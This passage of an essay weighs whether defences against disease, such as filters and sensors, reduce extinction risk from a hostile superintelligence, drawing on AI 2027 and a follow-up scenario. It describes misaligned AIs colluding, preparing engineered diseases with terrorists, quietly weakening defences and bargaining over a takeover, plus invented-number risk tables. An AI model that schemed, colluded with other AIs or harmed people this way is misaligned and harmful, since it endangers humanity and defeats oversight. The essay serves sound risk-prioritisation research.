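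Davidson thought people had some advantages over AIs plotting a takeover, since only one AI would have to inform on the others to expose the plot. People also have courts and are used to honouring contracts, while AIs planning to break the law together would have little reason to trust each other's promises. Finnveden agreed that people should try to make deals with AIs. But even if a generous offer could prevent a takeover, he put the chance that humanity would make one at less than 50%. He also thought that once AIs passed some level of ability, people couldn't judge which one was telling the truth about the others.

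In AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain's two main American rivals are only a month behind, and one of them aligns its AI. Two misaligned AIs, one American and one Chinese, join forces, gain influence over several countries' weapons and prepare engineered diseases with the help of terrorist groups. They still estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

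Deterrence works in this story much as Buterin hoped. An AI that would get nothing if it failed should attack only if its chance of winning is greater than the share it could get by bargaining. With a 10% chance of winning and a 75% share from bargaining, it should clearly bargain. Defences against disease would matter most if they lowered the AI's chance of winning from above that share to below it, say from 80% to 60%.

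This is fiction, and its author, Steven, says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo found the final treaty a bit too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in his group's role-playing exercises. But Steven also argues that an AI willing to do harm can look for any important field where attack is easier than defence and exploit it. He thinks the two AIs would eventually have succeeded this way if they had had more time. If he is right, excellent protection against disease would mainly lead them to attack in another field.

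### Plans better than ours

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Buterin takes the tools in the story one at a time and tries to show that each might fail, when a superintelligence would probably have a better plan than any we can come up with. He added that all the best AIs in the story are on the same side and could keep any crucial defence from working. He doubted that having more AI companies would help, since they would all train similar AIs on similar data.

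Demski's first point is a form of the argument for leaving the AI's method unspecified, and it likewise doesn't show that the AI's best plan would be good enough. People's preparations also affect which plans are available to the AI. The best plan in a world full of sensors and filters should be less likely to succeed than the best plan in a world without them, unless the best plan never involved disease.

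Buterin replies to this kind of objection that superintelligence should help both sides. He says that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligence can't write a program without security flaws, we should reconsider how powerful superintelligence is. That is a good answer if some of those copies work for us, but Demski's second point was that they wouldn't.

Filters and lamps in schools, offices and shops protect people who have never thought about the danger, which is one reason to prefer them to private stockpiles. A commenter, Viliam, thought the AI could prevent people from preparing, for instance by making preparation unfashionable, and guessed that less than 1% of the population would have protection. This would be a serious problem if everyone had to buy their own equipment.

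### A weaker and a stronger AI

Some of this disagreement arises because people have different AIs in mind. Suppose a hostile AI has five independent routes to extinction, one of which is disease. The table applies the formula for closing a route to three such AIs, using invented numbers.

| Hostile AI | Chance that disease works | Chance for each of the other four routes | Total risk | Total with disease closed |
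| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | 20% | 1% | 23.2% | 3.9% |
| Intermediate | 60% | 20% | 83.6% | 59.0% |
| Stronger | 95% | 95% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Closing the disease route removes about five-sixths of the risk from the weaker AI, which has almost nothing else to switch to. Closing that route lowers the risk from the stronger AI by about 0.0006 percentage points. People can therefore reasonably disagree about whether defences against disease are a priority or a distraction if they have different AIs in mind.

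Closing the disease route removes about 29% of the intermediate AI's risk, a smaller share than for the weaker AI. But the reduction is larger in percentage points, about 25 compared with 19, because the intermediate AI is much more dangerous with disease than the weaker AI and its other routes still fail fairly often. So as AI improves, defences may become more valuable for a while and then lose nearly all their value.

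Defences against disease keep a good part of their value even if we don't know which AI we will face. If the weaker and the stronger AI are equally likely, the total risk is 61.6%, and closing the disease route lowers it to 52%, with all of the reduction coming from the cases where the AI is the weaker one.

A weaker AI would also probably come first. If good defences made its attack fail, the survivors would know about the danger. They might then stop anyone from building a stronger AI, or they might repair the damage and carry on as before, in which case the defences would only have postponed the problem.

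### What a closed route still buys

A superintelligence with other ways to attack might still be worse off without disease. The disease in AI 2027 is quick and silent, and it leaves the factories intact. An attack by robots or drones would need large numbers of machines, which take time to build and are hard to hide. The extra time and warning would help only if people could still act, for example by cutting the power to data centres. They might have been able to in the story's 2027, but by 2030 they can't, because the AI already runs the factories and people are used to seeing drones everywhere.

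Defences also deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe an AI that loses almost nothing by waiting for years. Such an AI might quietly weaken the defences before it attacked. Deterrence would then give people time, but they would still have to use it to find out that the AI is hostile. An AI that expects people to replace it soon, or has a rival close behind, can't wait that long. It might have to choose between attacking with a poor chance of winning and making a deal.

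The least speculative benefit of these defences is protection from diseases that no hostile AI caused. Terrorists and careless laboratories could cause a pandemic with or without an AI's help, and more natural pandemics are certain. Clean indoor air protects people from all of these, and from ordinary flu. If the stronger AI in the table never arrives, or turns out to be friendly, people will still have had healthier buildings. Few other precautions against superintelligence would be useful if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

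Defences against disease also have drawbacks. Spending on filters leaves less money for other precautions, and governments that had dealt with the most familiar danger might feel safer from AI than they should.

### Defences or shared preconditions

The alternative is to work on what every route requires, such as a hostile goal or control over physical systems. To do as much good as a perfect defence against disease, this work would have to cut the chance of facing the weaker AI in the table by 83%, the intermediate one by 29% and the stronger one by almost nothing. If the AI were equally likely to be the weaker or the stronger one, the required cut would be about 16%.

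Kokotajlo favours working on the shared preconditions, at least for superintelligence. He says we deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would be impractical. He thinks it might be tolerable for some weaker AIs to be misaligned as long as the most powerful ones aren't. He also wants governments to regulate AGI development together, and thinks this could work even if attack is generally easier than defence.

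Buterin wants much the same regulation, and some of his proposals serve both purposes. Secure hardware to protect a power station from hackers could also help inspectors check that countries are obeying a treaty on AI chips. So the two approaches compete for money and people more than they conflict in principle.

Whether the next person or the next million dollars should go to preventing a hostile AI or to defending against disease depends on how much they would accomplish, as well as on the size of the risk. A 16% cut in the chance of a hostile AI might be far easier than a nearly perfect defence against every disease, or far harder. Nobody has shown that any current research programme would produce such a cut, whereas engineers know how to clean the air in a building.

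Ajeya reasoned similarly when she advised more generalists to move from AI safety to biosecurity, although she considered AI by far the greater risk. They could, for example, detect new pathogens, stockpile protective equipment or develop better ways to sterilise things. She thought the move would especially suit engineers, and people who were tired of not knowing whether their work on AI did any good.

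Replying to the reader who asked about overlap, Ajeya guessed that her figure for biology left out a misaligned AI using biological weapons to take over. She said biosecurity work might help against that too, so her comparison probably favoured AI somewhat. She didn't think this was a giant distortion, because biological weapons are only one path to a takeover.

The distortion could still matter quite a lot for someone choosing a career. The middle of her ranges is 25% for AI and 2% for biology, which makes the AI risk 12.5 times as large. If perfect defences against disease would also remove a tenth of the AI risk, they would prevent 4.5 percentage points of risk instead of the 2 she counted, and the AI risk would be only 5.6 times as large as the risk that biosecurity could remove. If the defences would remove just a fiftieth of the AI risk, the ratio would be 10, and her original comparison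 would be close enough.

Another reader objected that there was little evidence for any existential risk from biology, and that people who believed in it rarely explained what they feared. Ajeya gave the example of mirror life, which she said could be an existential risk if nobody prepared for it. Buterin said his argument about filters and sensors didn't cover some dangers, including mirror life, so some of the biological risk she wants people to work on may need other defences.
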